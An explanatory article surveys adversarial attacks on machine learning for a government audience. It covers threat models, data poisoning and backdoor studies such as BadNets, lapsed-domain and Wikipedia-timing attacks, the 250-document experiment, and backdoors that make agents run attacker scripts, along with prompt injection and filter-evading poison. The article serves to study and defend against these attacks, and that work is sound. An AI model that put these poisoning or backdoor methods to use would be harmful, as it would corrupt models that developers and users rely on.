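# Adversarial attacks on machine learning in government research: data poisoning, prompt injection and the case for a field of AI security

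## What it means to attack a machine learning system

Machine learning is a way of making software in which a computer derives a rule from examples instead of following one that a programmer wrote. A spam filter, for example, can learn how to score new messages from a large set that people have marked as spam or not. Attacking such a system means deliberately making it fail. An attacker may corrupt the examples, craft an input that the rule gets wrong, or query the system until it reveals something its owner meant to keep secret. Adversarial machine learning is the study of these attacks. AI security is the broader work of protecting AI systems from people who try to corrupt, misdirect or steal them.

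Attacks on machine learning are older than chatbots. In *Adversarial Machine Learning*, a taxonomy published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025) trace attacks on learned spam filters to 2004. They date the first corruption of training data to 2006, when researchers misled a program that generated signatures for computer worms. The taxonomy covers only deliberate attacks, so a model that misreads a smudged date is under attack only if somebody smudged the date to cause the error.

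### The parts of a system, and who can reach them

Suppose a government benefits office uses two typical machine learning systems. The first is a document assistant for staff. When a clerk types a question about a claim, the assistant finds the relevant letters, summarises them, drafts a reply and can send it. The second, a much smaller model, sorts scanned mail as it arrives and flags documents that look forged.

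The assistant is built on a large language model, a program that takes a stretch of text and predicts the next token (a word or a piece of one). Its predictions depend on its weights, which are billions of numbers set during training. In training, the computer predicts the next token of some real text, measures how far off the prediction was (the loss), and adjusts the weights slightly in the direction that would have made the loss smaller. It repeats this over a vast amount of text. Vassilev and colleagues cite an estimate of 11 trillion tokens for a model with 520 billion weights. Developers get this much text by scraping the public web, and nobody controls all of it. Some training sets are only lists of web addresses, so an attacker who buys a few of the listed domains can change what the next model learns from. This is the earliest point at which an adversary can affect the benefits office,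 and it may be years before the office buys the assistant.

A newly trained model continues text well but does not reliably follow instructions. The developer therefore fine-tunes it, or trains it further, on a smaller, better-chosen dataset. People write good answers for it to imitate. Other people compare pairs of answers, a second model learns to predict which they will prefer, and the developer trains the first model to produce answers that the second scores highly. Developers may recruit many people for this work, and any of them could be hostile.

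The benefits office rents access to a finished model over the internet, or downloads the weights and runs them on its own machines. Either way, it has to trust the supplier. A dishonest supplier, or someone who has tampered with an honest supplier's files, can deliver a model with a backdoor, which is hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger, such as a word or a pattern. An auditor can often find malicious code in ordinary open-source software by reading it, but nobody can read a model's several billion weights that way. The office may then fine-tune the model on its own past correspondence so that drafts match the house style. This gives everyone who can alter the archive a way to attack the model, including the claimants who wrote half of the correspondence.

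Once the assistant is in service, its weights stop changing, and the finished model is only run on new input, which is called inference. For each question, the surrounding software assembles a prompt from the system prompt (the standing instructions that the application's designer wrote), the clerk's question, and any documents that a search of the case files has turned up. Adding retrieved documents to the prompt is called retrieval-augmented generation. The model receives all of this as one sequence and continues it. The text therefore has at least three authors, and one of them may be a stranger who posted a letter to the office last week. The clerk can attack the assistant through the question box, and the stranger can do so through the letter without ever having seen the assistant.

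A language model connected to tools is called an agent. Software turns certain outputs of the model into actions, such as searching a database or sending an email, and feeds the results back to the model as text. An adversary who can steer the model's text may be able to steer its actions too, so an attack could do more harm. The mail-sorting model has no tools and takes no instructions, but a forger chooses exactly what input it receives. Anyone who can query either model and see its outputs can try to learn what is inside it.

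Machine learning systems are still vulnerable to conventional attacks, such as stealing a clerk's password or breaking into the server. Vassilev and colleagues leave these attacks to existing cybersecurity taxonomies.

### Threat models

Whether the assistant is secure depends on who is attacking it. A threat model describes what the attacker wants, knows and can change.

NIST groups attackers' goals into four categories. In an availability breakdown, the assistant becomes too slow or too broken for staff to use. In an integrity violation, it keeps working, but its output serves the attacker. A privacy compromise leaks something confidential, such as a claimant's file or the model's weights. The fourth goal, misuse enablement, applies only to generative systems, which produce text or images. The attacker tries to make the model do what its owner has forbidden, usually with a jailbreak, a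 prompt by which a user gets a model to break its developer's rules on what it may say or do.

Attackers differ in how much they know about the system. A white-box attacker knows everything, including the training data, the architecture and the weights. A black-box attacker can send queries and see the answers but knows little or nothing else. Gray-box attackers fall in between; they might know the architecture but not the weights. Researchers give attackers the very large advantage of white-box knowledge to find out how bad the worst case is. The difference between white-box and black-box attacks is smaller than it looks, because an attacker without access to the target's weights can often develop an attack on a substitute model and then use it on the target. Freely downloadable language models can serve as substitutes. Vassilev and colleagues report that recent black-box methods typically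 need fewer than 1,000 queries against image classifiers and similar models.

An attacker may also know which defence a system uses. An adaptive attack is designed with that knowledge to defeat the defence. Much of the argument over whether defences work depends on whether anyone has tested them against adaptive attacks.

Real attackers do not always use the mathematical optimisation common in the research literature. Vassilev and colleagues describe a case in which researchers examined 4,600 web pages that a commercial phishing detector had marked as uncertain and found 100 adversarial examples. The people behind those pages had used cropping, masking and blurring instead. The case is only suggestive, because the sample excluded any page that had fooled the detector completely.

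In practice, most attacks can be told apart by what the attacker is able to do, which NIST calls the attacker's capabilities. Some attackers can insert or alter training data, though they may not control how others label it. Some can modify the weights or the source code. Others can change only the inputs at inference or a document that the model will later retrieve, and some can only query the model.

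Three people might attack the benefits office, each with a different threat model:

- A claimant wants the office to approve a claim that it ought to refuse. She knows nothing about the model and can only send in documents.
- A foreign intelligence service wants the case files of certain people. It has downloaded the same base model that the office uses, though not the office's fine-tuned version, and it can both publish web pages and write letters.
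- A dishonest clerk wants help with a fraud that the assistant's rules forbid. He has a login and as many attempts as he likes.

A filter on incoming mail may stop the claimant, but it does little about the intelligence service's web pages and nothing about the clerk. Saying that the assistant "resists attack" is therefore almost meaningless without saying which attacker.

### Attack success rate

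The usual measure of an attack is its attack success rate, the share of attempts that produce the result the attacker wanted. Nearly all the difficulty in calculating it lies in deciding what counts as an attempt and what counts as a success.

Vassilev and colleagues complain that results in this literature are routinely incomparable, and two figures they quote illustrate the problem. For certain pairings of model and dataset, a small fixed set of queries recovered more than 60% of the prompts that were supposed to stay hidden. For certain models, researchers extracted private email addresses at rates above 8%. These rates can't be used to compare how exposed prompts and email addresses are, because they have different denominators and different criteria for success (the models sometimes attached an address to the wrong person). Both rates also apply only to certain models or datasets, and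 others leaked less.

Repetition matters as well. An attack that works 2% of the time sounds negligible. But if each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, then the chance of at least one success in k attempts is

1 − (1 − p)^k

and with p = 0.02 and k = 50 this comes to about 64%. For the dishonest clerk, who can try fifty phrasings in an afternoon, the second number is the relevant one. Independence is of course an idealisation. A defence that blocks one phrasing may block all fifty for the same reason, while a clerk who learns from his failures will do better than the formula.

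A success rate also depends on which attacks the testers ran. A better attack can only raise the rate, so a test gives a lower bound on what the best attacker could achieve. Vassilev and colleagues note that the field has a history of publishing defences that held against weak attacks and then failed against stronger ones. A reported rate of 1% might therefore reflect an excellent defence or weak test attacks.

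### Two ways of sorting the attacks

The current edition of the NIST taxonomy dates from March 2025, and NIST's *AI Research* page still pointed to it in August 2026. Vassilev and colleagues come from NIST, Northeastern University, Cisco, and the AI institutes of the American and British governments. The taxonomy sorts attacks by the type of system, the stage of the system's life at which the attack happens, and the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. One half covers predictive systems, such as the mail sorter, and the other covers generative systems, such as the assistant.

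Four kinds of attack matter most here. In data poisoning, an attacker adds or alters training data so that the model learns something the attacker wants. An evasion attack changes an input to a trained model to make the model give a wrong answer. Prompt injection is text that a language model treats as an instruction even though the text's author has no authority to instruct the model. It is indirect when the attacker places the text in material that the model reads for its user, such as a letter from a stranger. Extraction attacks recover information about the training data, the prompt or the model.

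The National Security Agency (NSA), the American signals-intelligence agency, has a much shorter scheme. Its web page *Super Intelligence Security Center* defines security as protecting systems from "learning, doing, and revealing the wrong thing". Fortune's *NSA starts AI security center with eye on China and Russia* (2023), an Associated Press story, reported the opening of the centre as an artificial intelligence security centre. The agency has since replaced "artificial intelligence" in the name with "super intelligence".

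The four families fit the two schemes roughly as follows. The NIST columns follow the taxonomy, but the placement under the NSA's three verbs is an interpretation.

| Attack | In the benefits office | Attacker's reach (NIST) | Attacker's goal (NIST) | Wrong thing (NSA) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data poisoning | Planted text gets into the training data | Training data | Availability, integrity; privacy through some backdoors | Learning |
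| Evasion | A forger alters a scan so that the mail sorter passes it | Inputs after training, or queries | Integrity | Doing |
| Prompt injection | A letter contains instructions to the assistant | Queries if direct, outside documents if indirect | Availability, integrity, privacy, misuse | Doing, revealing |
| Extraction | Someone questions the model to learn its secrets | Mostly queries | Privacy | Revealing |

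The NSA's phrase is easy to remember and sorts the simple cases well, but other attacks are harder to place. A model with a backdoor learned the wrong thing in training but does nothing wrong until somebody supplies the trigger, which is why NIST lists backdoor attacks as needing control of both the training data and the later input. Prompt injection can also involve two of the verbs, since the stranger's letter might cause the assistant to do the wrong thing, such as emailing out a case file, and so reveal the wrong thing. Attacks on availability fit worst, because an assistant that a planted instruction keeps busy with a pointless task has learned nothing wrong and revealed nothing, though the NSA's longer explanation does mention availability alongside confidentiality and integrity.

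The NIST scheme is more useful for planning a defence, because "doing the wrong thing" covers both the altered scan and the planted letter, and the office would need quite different protections against each.

Extraction comes in several forms, many of which require only query access. In membership inference, the attacker tries to find out whether a particular record was in the training data. That alone can be damaging if, for example, the data came from patients with a rare disease. Because training lowers the model's loss on the examples used, the simplest method is to measure the loss on the record and guess that it was in the training data if the loss falls below a threshold. Model inversion reconstructs a typical member of a class as the model represents it, such as a representative face, but does not directly recover the training examples. In model extraction, the attacker copies the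 model by submitting queries and using the answers to calculate its weights or train an imitation. According to results that Vassilev and colleagues summarise, an exact copy is unattainable, and even a functionally equivalent one requires a prohibitive amount of computation in general. Researchers have nevertheless recovered one layer of commercial language models, up to symmetries, through queries alone. A partial copy is often used to prepare another attack, because it moves a black-box attacker closer to the white-box position. Differential privacy, a training method that adds calibrated noise to limit what anyone can learn about a single record, bounds the success of membership inference. It offers no guarantee against model extraction, because it protects the data rather than the model.

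### The claim to a new field

Oak Ridge National Laboratory (ORNL), a US Department of Energy laboratory in Tennessee, founded its Center for AI Security Research in 2023. "We're defining a new field of AI security research," said the center's founding director, Edmon Begoli. Vassilev and colleagues counted more than 11,354 papers on adversarial machine learning between 2021 and July 2024, so a field of some sort already existed. Begoli's claim is more interesting if it means that attacks on AI systems need their own methods, tests and specialists, and that existing cybersecurity cannot simply treat them as another kind of software flaw.

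Government agencies do not obviously agree on whether AI security needs its own field. NSA describes protecting the AI development process as an extension of existing secure software practices. NIST holds that some of the risks are common to all software, but that existing frameworks cannot comprehensively deal with evasion, model extraction or membership inference. Even so, it is building its planned guidance for AI assistants and agents on its existing catalogue of security controls. Vassilev and colleagues make what may be the best argument for a separate field. Modern cryptography often rests on algorithms that can be proved secure under stated conditions, whereas widely used machine learning algorithms have no such proofs, and engineers mostly adopt defences because they appear to work. Begoli's claim therefore depends on whether poisoning, evasion and prompt injection differ enough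 from older attacks, both in how they work and in how they defeat defences, to need their own research field.

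## How poisoned training data changes a model

A developer trains a model by adjusting its weights until the loss on the training data is low. In data poisoning, the attacker leaves that procedure alone and changes the data, so that a developer who does everything correctly still ends up with the model the attacker wanted. Researchers usually state this as two optimisation problems, one nested in the other:

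θ*(P) = argmin over θ of L(C ∪ P, θ)

P* = argmax over P of A(T, θ*(P)), where P contains at most n examples

The first line is the developer's problem. C is the clean training data, P is the set of poisoned examples, and the developer unknowingly trains on the mixture, C ∪ P. θ stands for the model's weights, and L(C ∪ P, θ) is the model's loss on that mixture. "Argmin" means the value that makes the following expression as small as possible, so θ*(P) is the trained model, which depends on the poison. The second line is the attacker's problem. T is a set of inputs the attacker cares about, and A scores how well the trained model's behaviour on T serves the attacker. "Argmax" means the value that makes the score as large as possible, so P* is the best poison the attacker can find with a budget of n examples. This version follows *Hyperparameter Learning under Data Poisoning* (2023), which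 assumes a white-box attacker who also knows any defence.

As a simple example of how the two problems are connected, suppose that the benefits office's model has a single weight θ, which estimates the size of a typical claim. Its loss is the sum of the squared differences between θ and the claims on file, so the θ that minimises the loss is the average claim. If 99 genuine claims average 100 and the attacker wants to raise the estimate to 110, he solves (99 × 100 + x)/100 = 110 and files one claim for x = 1,100. With 199 genuine claims averaging 100, the same poisoned claim would raise the estimate only to 105. Clean data dilutes poison in this model, and much of the research on language models long assumed something similar.

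A real network has no such formula for θ*. To score each candidate P exactly, the attacker would have to train the whole network on the mixture from scratch. *MetaPoison* (2020) describes the exact problem as intractable for deep networks and approximates it. Back-gradient descent is a related shortcut in which the attacker runs a few training steps and calculates how a small change to the poison would have altered the result. *Dataset Security for Machine Learning* (2020) treats most other poisoning methods as rules of thumb for solving the same two-level problem. In the large language-model experiments below, the researchers skipped this optimisation and wrote poison that seemed likely to work.

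### What the attacker can aim for

The variants of poisoning differ mainly in T and A. If T is a fair sample of ordinary inputs and A is the model's loss on them, the attacker wants to make the model worse at everything. In *A Convex-Analytic Reformulation for Poisoning Attacks on Logistic Regression* (2026), the attacker first fixes the labels of the planted examples, then searches for the features that most reduce accuracy on clean data. A cruder method is label flipping, in which the attacker marks forged letters as genuine and genuine ones as forged. Either way, the developer will see the damage as soon as they test the model on held-out data.

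A targeted attack is harder to notice because T contains only a few inputs. A forger might want the mail sorter to pass one particular letter and not care what it does with the rest. *Data Poisoning in Deep Learning* (2025) treats the attacker's problem in this case as a minimisation, because he wants the model's loss to be low when it gives his chosen answer on the inputs in T.

To plant a backdoor, the attacker sets T to all inputs that contain the trigger. A rewards the chosen behaviour on those inputs and, usually, normal behaviour on all others. The normal behaviour keeps the backdoor hidden, because a developer who does not know the trigger will see the model pass its tests.

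Checking labels is not enough to stop these attacks. *Poison Frogs! Targeted Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks* (Shafahi, Huang and colleagues, 2018) showed that correctly labelled pictures can poison an image classifier. The attacker slightly alters a picture of one kind of object until the network's internal representation of it is close to that of the target, the picture the attacker wants misclassified. A person still sees the original object and labels it correctly. When the network learns to put the altered picture in its correct class, it tends to put the target there too. One altered picture was enough when the developer retrained only part of an existing network. When the developer trained the entire network, the attack needed about 50, each blended with a faint copy of the target. *MetaPoison* later reported success against networks trained from random starting weights.

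In *BadNets*, Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017) gave the best-known early demonstration of a backdoor. They took a network that reads handwritten digits, copied some of its training images, added a bright pixel or a small pattern to a corner of each copy, and gave the copies false labels. In one version, each false label was the next digit up. After retraining, the network's average error on clean images was 0.48%, against 0.50% for a network trained only on clean images, and it gave the attacker's answer on more than 99% of marked images. The attack worked with as little as 10% of the training set poisoned, though that is still far more than anyone could plant in a web-scale dataset.

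Gu and colleagues then trained a detector on 8,612 images of American traffic signs, using a sticker about the size of a Post-it note as the trigger. With each of three sticker designs, the detector mistook more than 90% of stop signs bearing the sticker for speed-limit signs. Its accuracy on clean images stayed between 87.1% and 90.2%, compared with 90.0% for a detector trained on unpoisoned data. They also put a yellow Post-it note on a real stop sign near their office, and the detector labelled it a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence.

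The backdoor also partly survived retraining. When Gu and colleagues retrained a backdoored detector on clean data to recognize Swedish signs, it scored 74.9% on clean images and 61.6% on images with the trigger. A network without the backdoor dropped only from 72.7% to 70.2%. Amplifying the neurons that responded to the trigger widened the gap but somewhat reduced accuracy on clean images.

The attacker in *BadNets*, however, controlled the entire training process, and Gu and colleagues sometimes had to change training settings to make the digit attack work. Their results therefore apply most directly to the dishonest supplier the benefits office might get a model from. Someone who can only put material on the web doesn't control the settings or the labels, and first has to get the material into the training set.

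### Getting poison into web-scale data

Much of the early literature assumed that the attacker could alter the training data. *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) describes two ways an outsider could do this.

The first attack, which Carlini and colleagues call split-view poisoning, works because many large image datasets are only lists of web addresses with captions. The maintainer looks at an image when compiling the list, but each developer downloads it later, possibly years later. In the meantime, the owner of the domain may stop paying for it. Anyone can then buy the domain and replace the image for every developer who downloads the dataset afterward. The buyer can't change the caption, so he looks for addresses whose captions suit his purpose.

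In 2023, an attacker could have bought enough lapsed domains for $60 a year to control at least 0.01% of LAION-400M or COYO-700M, two image collections with roughly 400 million and 750 million entries. COYO-700M was vulnerable on the day its maintainers released it. They had spent nearly a year compiling it, and by then domains hosting 0.1% of its images had lapsed and could be bought for less than $1,000.

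Carlini and colleagues bought some of the lapsed domains and logged the requests to find out whether anybody still downloaded these lists. They counted more than 800 downloads that they could have poisoned, though their server returned only error messages. They then replaced 1,000 images, or 0.00025% of the total, in their own copy of LAION-400M and trained a model on the result. The model misclassified the chosen image in 60% of trials. Attacks intended to make a safety filter flag a harmless picture as indecent worked more than 90% of the time.

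The second method, frontrunning, requires control of a page for only a few minutes. Developers who train on Wikipedia use periodic copies of the whole encyclopedia. Editors usually remove vandalism quickly, so a malicious edit made at a random time will probably be gone before the next copy. But the English Wikipedia began its copies on fixed dates and copied articles in a fixed order at a steady pace. Carlini and colleagues could therefore use the timing of the previous copy to predict when a given article would be copied, usually to within about 30 minutes. An attacker could make the edit just before then, and it would remain in the copy even if an editor reverted it soon afterwards.

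They estimated that an attacker could have got malicious edits into 6.5% of English Wikipedia's articles this way. For other languages the figure ranged from 0.95% to 25.3%. The researchers calculated these figures from past edit histories, without editing any articles. They left out the address bans and rate limits that Wikipedia would impose on anyone who tried this at scale, so the true share would surely be lower, although an attacker would need far less than 6.5%.

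Ordinary security tools can do much to reduce both weaknesses. To guard against split-view poisoning, a maintainer can publish a cryptographic hash of each file, a short fingerprint that no longer matches if the file is altered. Six of the datasets now include hashes. But websites constantly resize and re-encode images for innocent reasons, which also breaks the match. In one dataset, 2.9 million of the original 3.3 million images were still online, but only 1.1 million matched their original hashes, so a developer who insists on a match loses most of the data. Carlini and colleagues suggested that Wikipedia's articles be copied in random order, or that each copy be held back until trusted editors have had time to correct it.

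Hashes do not help when the attacker's text was on the page from the start. In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) estimated the chance that an automated comment posted by an attacker on someone else's website ends up in training data. Of 181,857 pages in a public web crawl, 3.4% had a comment section. When the researchers replaced real comments with poison in their own copies of such pages, 71.9% of the poison survived the conversion to plain text, and 5.5% of that passed the filters that developers use to remove junk. Multiplying the three rates (0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055) gives about 0.13% of pages. The researchers ruled out advertisements as a route because their content did not appear in the extracted text.

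An inclusion rate of 0.13% is hard to interpret without knowing how many poisoned documents an attack needs.

### The 250-document experiment

In 2025, the UK AI Security Institute (part of the British government), the Alan Turing Institute (Britain's national institute for data science and AI) and Anthropic (the developer of the Claude models) studied how much poisoned data an attack needs. Earlier work had assumed that an attacker controls some percentage of the training data, often 0.1%. Because larger models train on more data, that assumption implies that they are harder to poison. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a fixed number of documents would be enough.

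They trained language models from scratch at four sizes: 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion weights. Each model received about 20 tokens of text per weight. This ratio is called Chinchilla-optimal because the Chinchilla study found that it makes the best use of a fixed amount of computation. At each size, they scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random through the training data. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half and double the usual amount of text, for a total of 24 configurations. They trained each configuration three times with different random seeds, producing 72 models.

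The trigger was the word SUDO in angle brackets. Each poisoned document opened with up to 1,000 characters of real text, followed by the trigger and then 400 to 900 random tokens. A model that learned from these documents would continue ordinary text normally but produce gibberish after the trigger. Souly and colleagues chose this behaviour partly because they could measure it during pretraining, without first fine-tuning the model.

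The researchers measured gibberish by its perplexity, which is high when a text's tokens are improbable. If every token had a probability of 1 in 50, for example, the perplexity would be 50. They gave each model 300 ordinary passages, with and without the trigger at the end, and compared the perplexity of the text the model generated next. They counted an attack as successful if the trigger raised perplexity by more than 50, an increase that meant the text was visibly degraded.

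No attack succeeded with 100 poisoned documents, but with 250 the attack worked at every model size, and the increase in perplexity exceeded 200 by the end of training. Models of different sizes picked up the backdoor after seeing similar numbers of poisoned documents, although these numbers were closer in the runs with 500 than in those with 250. In the 250-document runs that Anthropic charted, the smallest model picked up the backdoor last and ended with the weakest effect.

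For the largest model, the poison was a tiny share of the training data. A model with 13 billion weights, at 20 tokens per weight, trains on 260 billion tokens. The poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens each, so

250 × 1,680 = 420,000 poisoned tokens

420,000 / 260,000,000,000 ≈ 0.0000016, or 0.00016%

which is about one token in 620,000. Under the older assumption of 0.1%, the attacker would have needed 260 million tokens, or some 155,000 documents of the same length.

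In the toy model of claims, extra clean data diluted the poison because every genuine claim pulled θ back towards 100. Extra clean data does not dilute the poison here, because the trigger hardly ever occurs in clean text, so clean documents give the model almost no evidence about what should follow it. Souly and colleagues also point out that larger models learn from fewer examples, which could offset any dilution. Both effects may be at work, but larger models' faster learning cannot explain why a model of a given size needed about as many poisoned documents when its clean data doubled.

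Souly and colleagues found the same pattern with a different backdoor. They took a half-trained model with 6.9 billion weights and taught it to switch from English to German after a trigger. Across poisoning rates from 0.1% to 5%, the attack's success depended mostly on how many poisoned examples the model was trained on. Packing many of them into the same training batch made the attack less efficient. Souly and colleagues suspect that the attack requires a certain number of separate updates on poisoned data.

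The 250-document figure has several limits. Producing gibberish is low-stakes and probably easy to teach, and Anthropic notes that earlier work found it harder to plant backdoors that affect code or bypass safety rules. The models were also small. Carlini and colleagues estimate that a model with 500 billion weights would need 11 trillion tokens of training data, about forty times the weights and tokens of the largest model tested here. Nobody knows whether 250 documents would still be enough at that scale. Souly and colleagues also did not put these models through the fine-tuning that turns a raw model into an assistant. When they continued pretraining the German-switching model on clean data, the backdoor slowly weakened.

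Access to the training set may also matter more than the number of documents. Anthropic argues that attackers have always been limited mainly by the difficulty of getting any material into a training set, since anyone who could guarantee the inclusion of one page could make that page longer. Graf and colleagues estimate that, at an inclusion rate of 0.13%, an attacker would have to comment on roughly 190,000 pages to place 250 in the final dataset, which they consider feasible with automated posting. But their comments averaged 37.5 words, a small fraction of the length of Souly and colleagues' documents, so the two results together do not describe a tested attack. Gibberish would also be a poor choice of poison if the developer has another model rewrite web text before training. Graf and colleagues found that such rewriting removed gibberish, while about two-thirds of planted false claims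 survived.

### Fine-tuning and more dangerous backdoors

Attackers can also poison a model during fine-tuning, when datasets are much smaller and developers often rely on crowdsourced or community contributions, as *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (2026) notes. Souly and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a freely downloadable assistant, to refuse harmful requests unless they contained a trigger. They varied the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples, and the attack's success still depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples. They got similar results with GPT-3.5 Turbo through OpenAI's public fine-tuning service.

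*SilentCall* (2026) tested a backdoor that made a small agent issue hidden tool calls. The researchers fine-tuned the model 161 times with different mixtures of poisoned and clean data, and counted the backdoor as installed if it worked at least 90% of the time. Again, installation depended on the number of poisoned examples, not their share. Near the threshold, the outcome varied with the random seed and could not be predicted from the training loss. Clean data did, however, keep the behaviour tied to the trigger. When poisoned examples outnumbered clean ones, the agent began to misbehave without the trigger, so the backdoor was no longer hidden.

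*Homeopathic Learning* (2026) reports a backdoor that clean data strengthened. The researchers fine-tuned Qwen3-8B, another open model, to answer in German when a prompt mentioned the name Michael. The model never did so when they trained it on the poisoned examples alone, however long the training ran, but the backdoor appeared when they added clean examples to the same poison. In a dataset fixed at 30,000 examples, the model answered in German 58.7% of the time when 30% of the data was poisoned, and 0% of the time when all of it was. A developer who tested a suspicious batch of data by training on it alone would have found nothing wrong. Because the share of poison mattered here, the rule that only the number of poisoned examples counts applies to some backdoors over the range that researchers have tried, and isn't a general law. All three studies support a more robust conclusion, that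 a developer can't rely on clean data to counteract poison.

An attack on the web text used in pretraining faces a further obstacle, because the developer will then fine-tune the model on data that the attacker has never touched. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested whether a backdoor would survive this. They pretrained models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion weights on 100 billion tokens, of which 0.1% were poison, then used clean data to turn each model into an agent that types commands on a computer. The backdoor was meant to make the agent download and run a script from the attacker's address. Since the attacker could rewrite the script at any time, he could in effect make the agent do whatever he liked.

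The backdoor survived, though how well depended on the trigger. One trigger was a string of rare characters that the attacker would have to put where the agent would read it. The other was an ordinary file path containing a particular company's name, which would occur naturally on that company's computers. In models with 4 billion weights, the attack success rate was 10.5% with the rare string and 92.7% with the file path. File paths that had never appeared in the poisoned data also worked as triggers. The poisoned agents almost never issued the command without the trigger, and they did about as well as clean ones on ordinary tasks.

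These rates count a prompt as a success if at least one of 32 attempts produced the command, so a score of 92.7% could mean a success rate of only about 8% per attempt. Counting this way is reasonable for an agent that encounters the same trigger every day, but the figures are not comparable with success rates for single attempts. The poison was also far more than a handful of documents, since 0.1% of 100 billion tokens is 100 million. The lowest rate that affected the largest model, 0.0005%, amounted to 500,000 tokens, slightly more than Souly and colleagues used.

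Poisoned data worked better when it stated the rule as a fact in ordinary prose, for example in a note about a software change, than when it consisted of fake transcripts of an agent obeying the trigger. Hu and colleagues suggest that clean fine-tuning teaches the agent how to use its tools but doesn't correct the false rule it learned. If so, the more effective poison is also harder to find, because it has no distinctive format for a filter to detect.

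Two studies found opposite results on whether larger models are more at risk. In Hu and colleagues' experiment, the success rate with the file-path trigger rose from 13.1% to 51.9% to 92.7% as the models grew. Graf and colleagues trained models with 65 million to 1.3 billion weights on text that favoured one company over another, such as Airbus over Boeing. After clean fine-tuning, the smallest model kept about 40% of the bias, while those with 709 million weights or more kept under 15%. A likely reason for the difference is that Graf and colleagues' poison had no trigger. It shifted the models' general opinions, which fine-tuning also affects, whereas ordinary fine-tuning data contains nothing about a file path that should set off a download. Hu and colleagues also gave every model the same amount of text, so their larger models did not get the extra clean data that a developer would normally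 use. It isn't safe to assume that either trend holds for models a hundred times larger.

### Poisoning outside the laboratory

Confirmed cases of poisoning are scarce. Carlini and colleagues searched two image datasets for domains that had changed hands and now served different pictures. They found none in the larger dataset and one in the smaller, owned by a speculator who was using it to show advertisements. This is some evidence that one kind of attack had not occurred up to 2023, but it is no evidence either way about planted text.

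Banerjee and Aarne (2026), in *AI Integrity*, claim that attacks are already happening. Their example is a security researcher known as Pliny the Liberator, who put text in public code repositories. They write that the Chinese model DeepSeek R1 later trained on this text, which let users bypass the model's safety rules. They rely on an account that Pliny co-wrote. The account may well be right, but a decisive test would require training the same model without the planted text, which only DeepSeek could realistically do.

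The case that comes up most often is the Pravda network, a group of websites that republish pro-Kremlin material in many languages. *TildeOpen LLM* (2026), which documents a language model for European languages, reports that a French government agency exposed the network in February 2024 and counted more than 190 sites. The sites published over 3.6 million articles in 2024. Because few people seem to read them, some researchers believe the articles are really aimed at AI, a practice they call "LLM grooming". The researchers who coined the term were fairly cautious about motive, writing only of a "potential intent" in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists article *Russian networks flood the Internet with propaganda, aiming to corrupt AI chatbots*.

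The most widely quoted evidence is a test by NewsGuard, a company that tracks disinformation. It asked ten chatbots about false stories that the Pravda network had spread, and The Japan Times reported that they repeated the falsehoods more than 33% of the time. According to the Ukrainian outlet United24 Media, the test covered 15 stories, every chatbot repeated some of the disinformation, and seven of the ten cited specific Pravda articles.

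A chatbot can repeat a Pravda story for two reasons. The story may have been in its training data and affected its weights, which would be data poisoning. Or the chatbot may have searched the web, found a Pravda page and summarised it, in which case its weights never changed. Planting text for a model to retrieve belongs with prompt injection and related attacks. A citation to a specific article suggests that the chatbot searched the web. NewsGuard, in a passage quoted by Meduza, an independent Russian news site, described the network as infiltrating the "retrieved data" of chatbots. The dates also suggest search, because the 15 stories ran up to February 2025 and press reports of the test appeared in early March. The newest stories can hardly have been in the training data of chatbots already in public use.

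Search can also produce this result without any deliberate manipulation of AI. If a false story is obscure enough, no reliable outlet will have refuted it, and a search will return the pages of whoever invented it. The 33% figure therefore can't establish whether the network poisoned a model. To test that, researchers would have to turn search off and, ideally, compare models trained with and without the network's articles.

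The Pravda network may still be able to influence models through their training data. At an assumed average of 500 tokens each, 3.6 million articles come to 1.8 billion tokens, or about 0.016% of an 11-trillion-token training set. Graf and colleagues were able to shift the preferences of their small models with shares in this range. In practice the share would be lower, perhaps much lower, because the network mostly copies existing material and developers remove duplicates. The network's material can also enter training sets indirectly through Wikipedia, which most developers train on. DFRLab's *Russia-linked Pravda network cited on Wikipedia, LLMs, and X* (2025), an investigation by the Atlantic Council's Digital Forensic Research Lab and the Finnish company CheckFirst, found that Wikipedia articles often cited Pravda sites as sources.

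The developers of TildeOpen excluded the network's sites from their training data because of this risk. A list of banned sites probably blocks only some of the propaganda. *SWARM* (Tonneau, Dubey and colleagues, 2026) had people label Russian propaganda in search results and found that such a list missed most of the documents supporting it, because mainstream sites carried the same claims.

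## Finding and removing hidden backdoors

### Filtering the training data

Developers can filter training data by source, using a list of banned websites, or by content, for example by having a language model read each document and discard the suspicious ones. Banerjee and Aarne group such filters under data auditing, together with provenance records, which are auditable logs of what data went into a model and where it came from. Auditing can catch poisoned data before the developer pays for a training run.

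A content filter can only work if poisoned text looks different from clean text. In many published attacks, it does. The strings of random tokens in the 250-document experiment, for example, would stand out to anyone who looked for them. But *Phantom Transfer* (Draganov, Dur and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack whose poisoned text looks almost the same as clean text.

Their attack builds on an earlier finding, subliminal learning, in which a model picks up a trait from another model's output even though that output is unrelated to the trait. For instance, a model trained on strings of random numbers from another model picked up its preference for owls. The original effect mostly disappeared when the two models were of different types, which made it less useful to an attacker.

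To make the poisoned data, Draganov and colleagues instructed a "teacher" model to love a chosen target, such as the United Kingdom, and had it answer the 52,000 prompts of Alpaca, a public fine-tuning dataset, as concisely as possible. They removed every answer that matched one of about 100 patterns for British references, such as "Parliament" or "sterling". Another model then rated each remaining answer three times for pro-British sentiment, and they removed any with a rating above zero. The answers that were left, such as a conversion of 15 degrees Celsius to 59 degrees Fahrenheit, looked like ordinary data for training a model to be brief.

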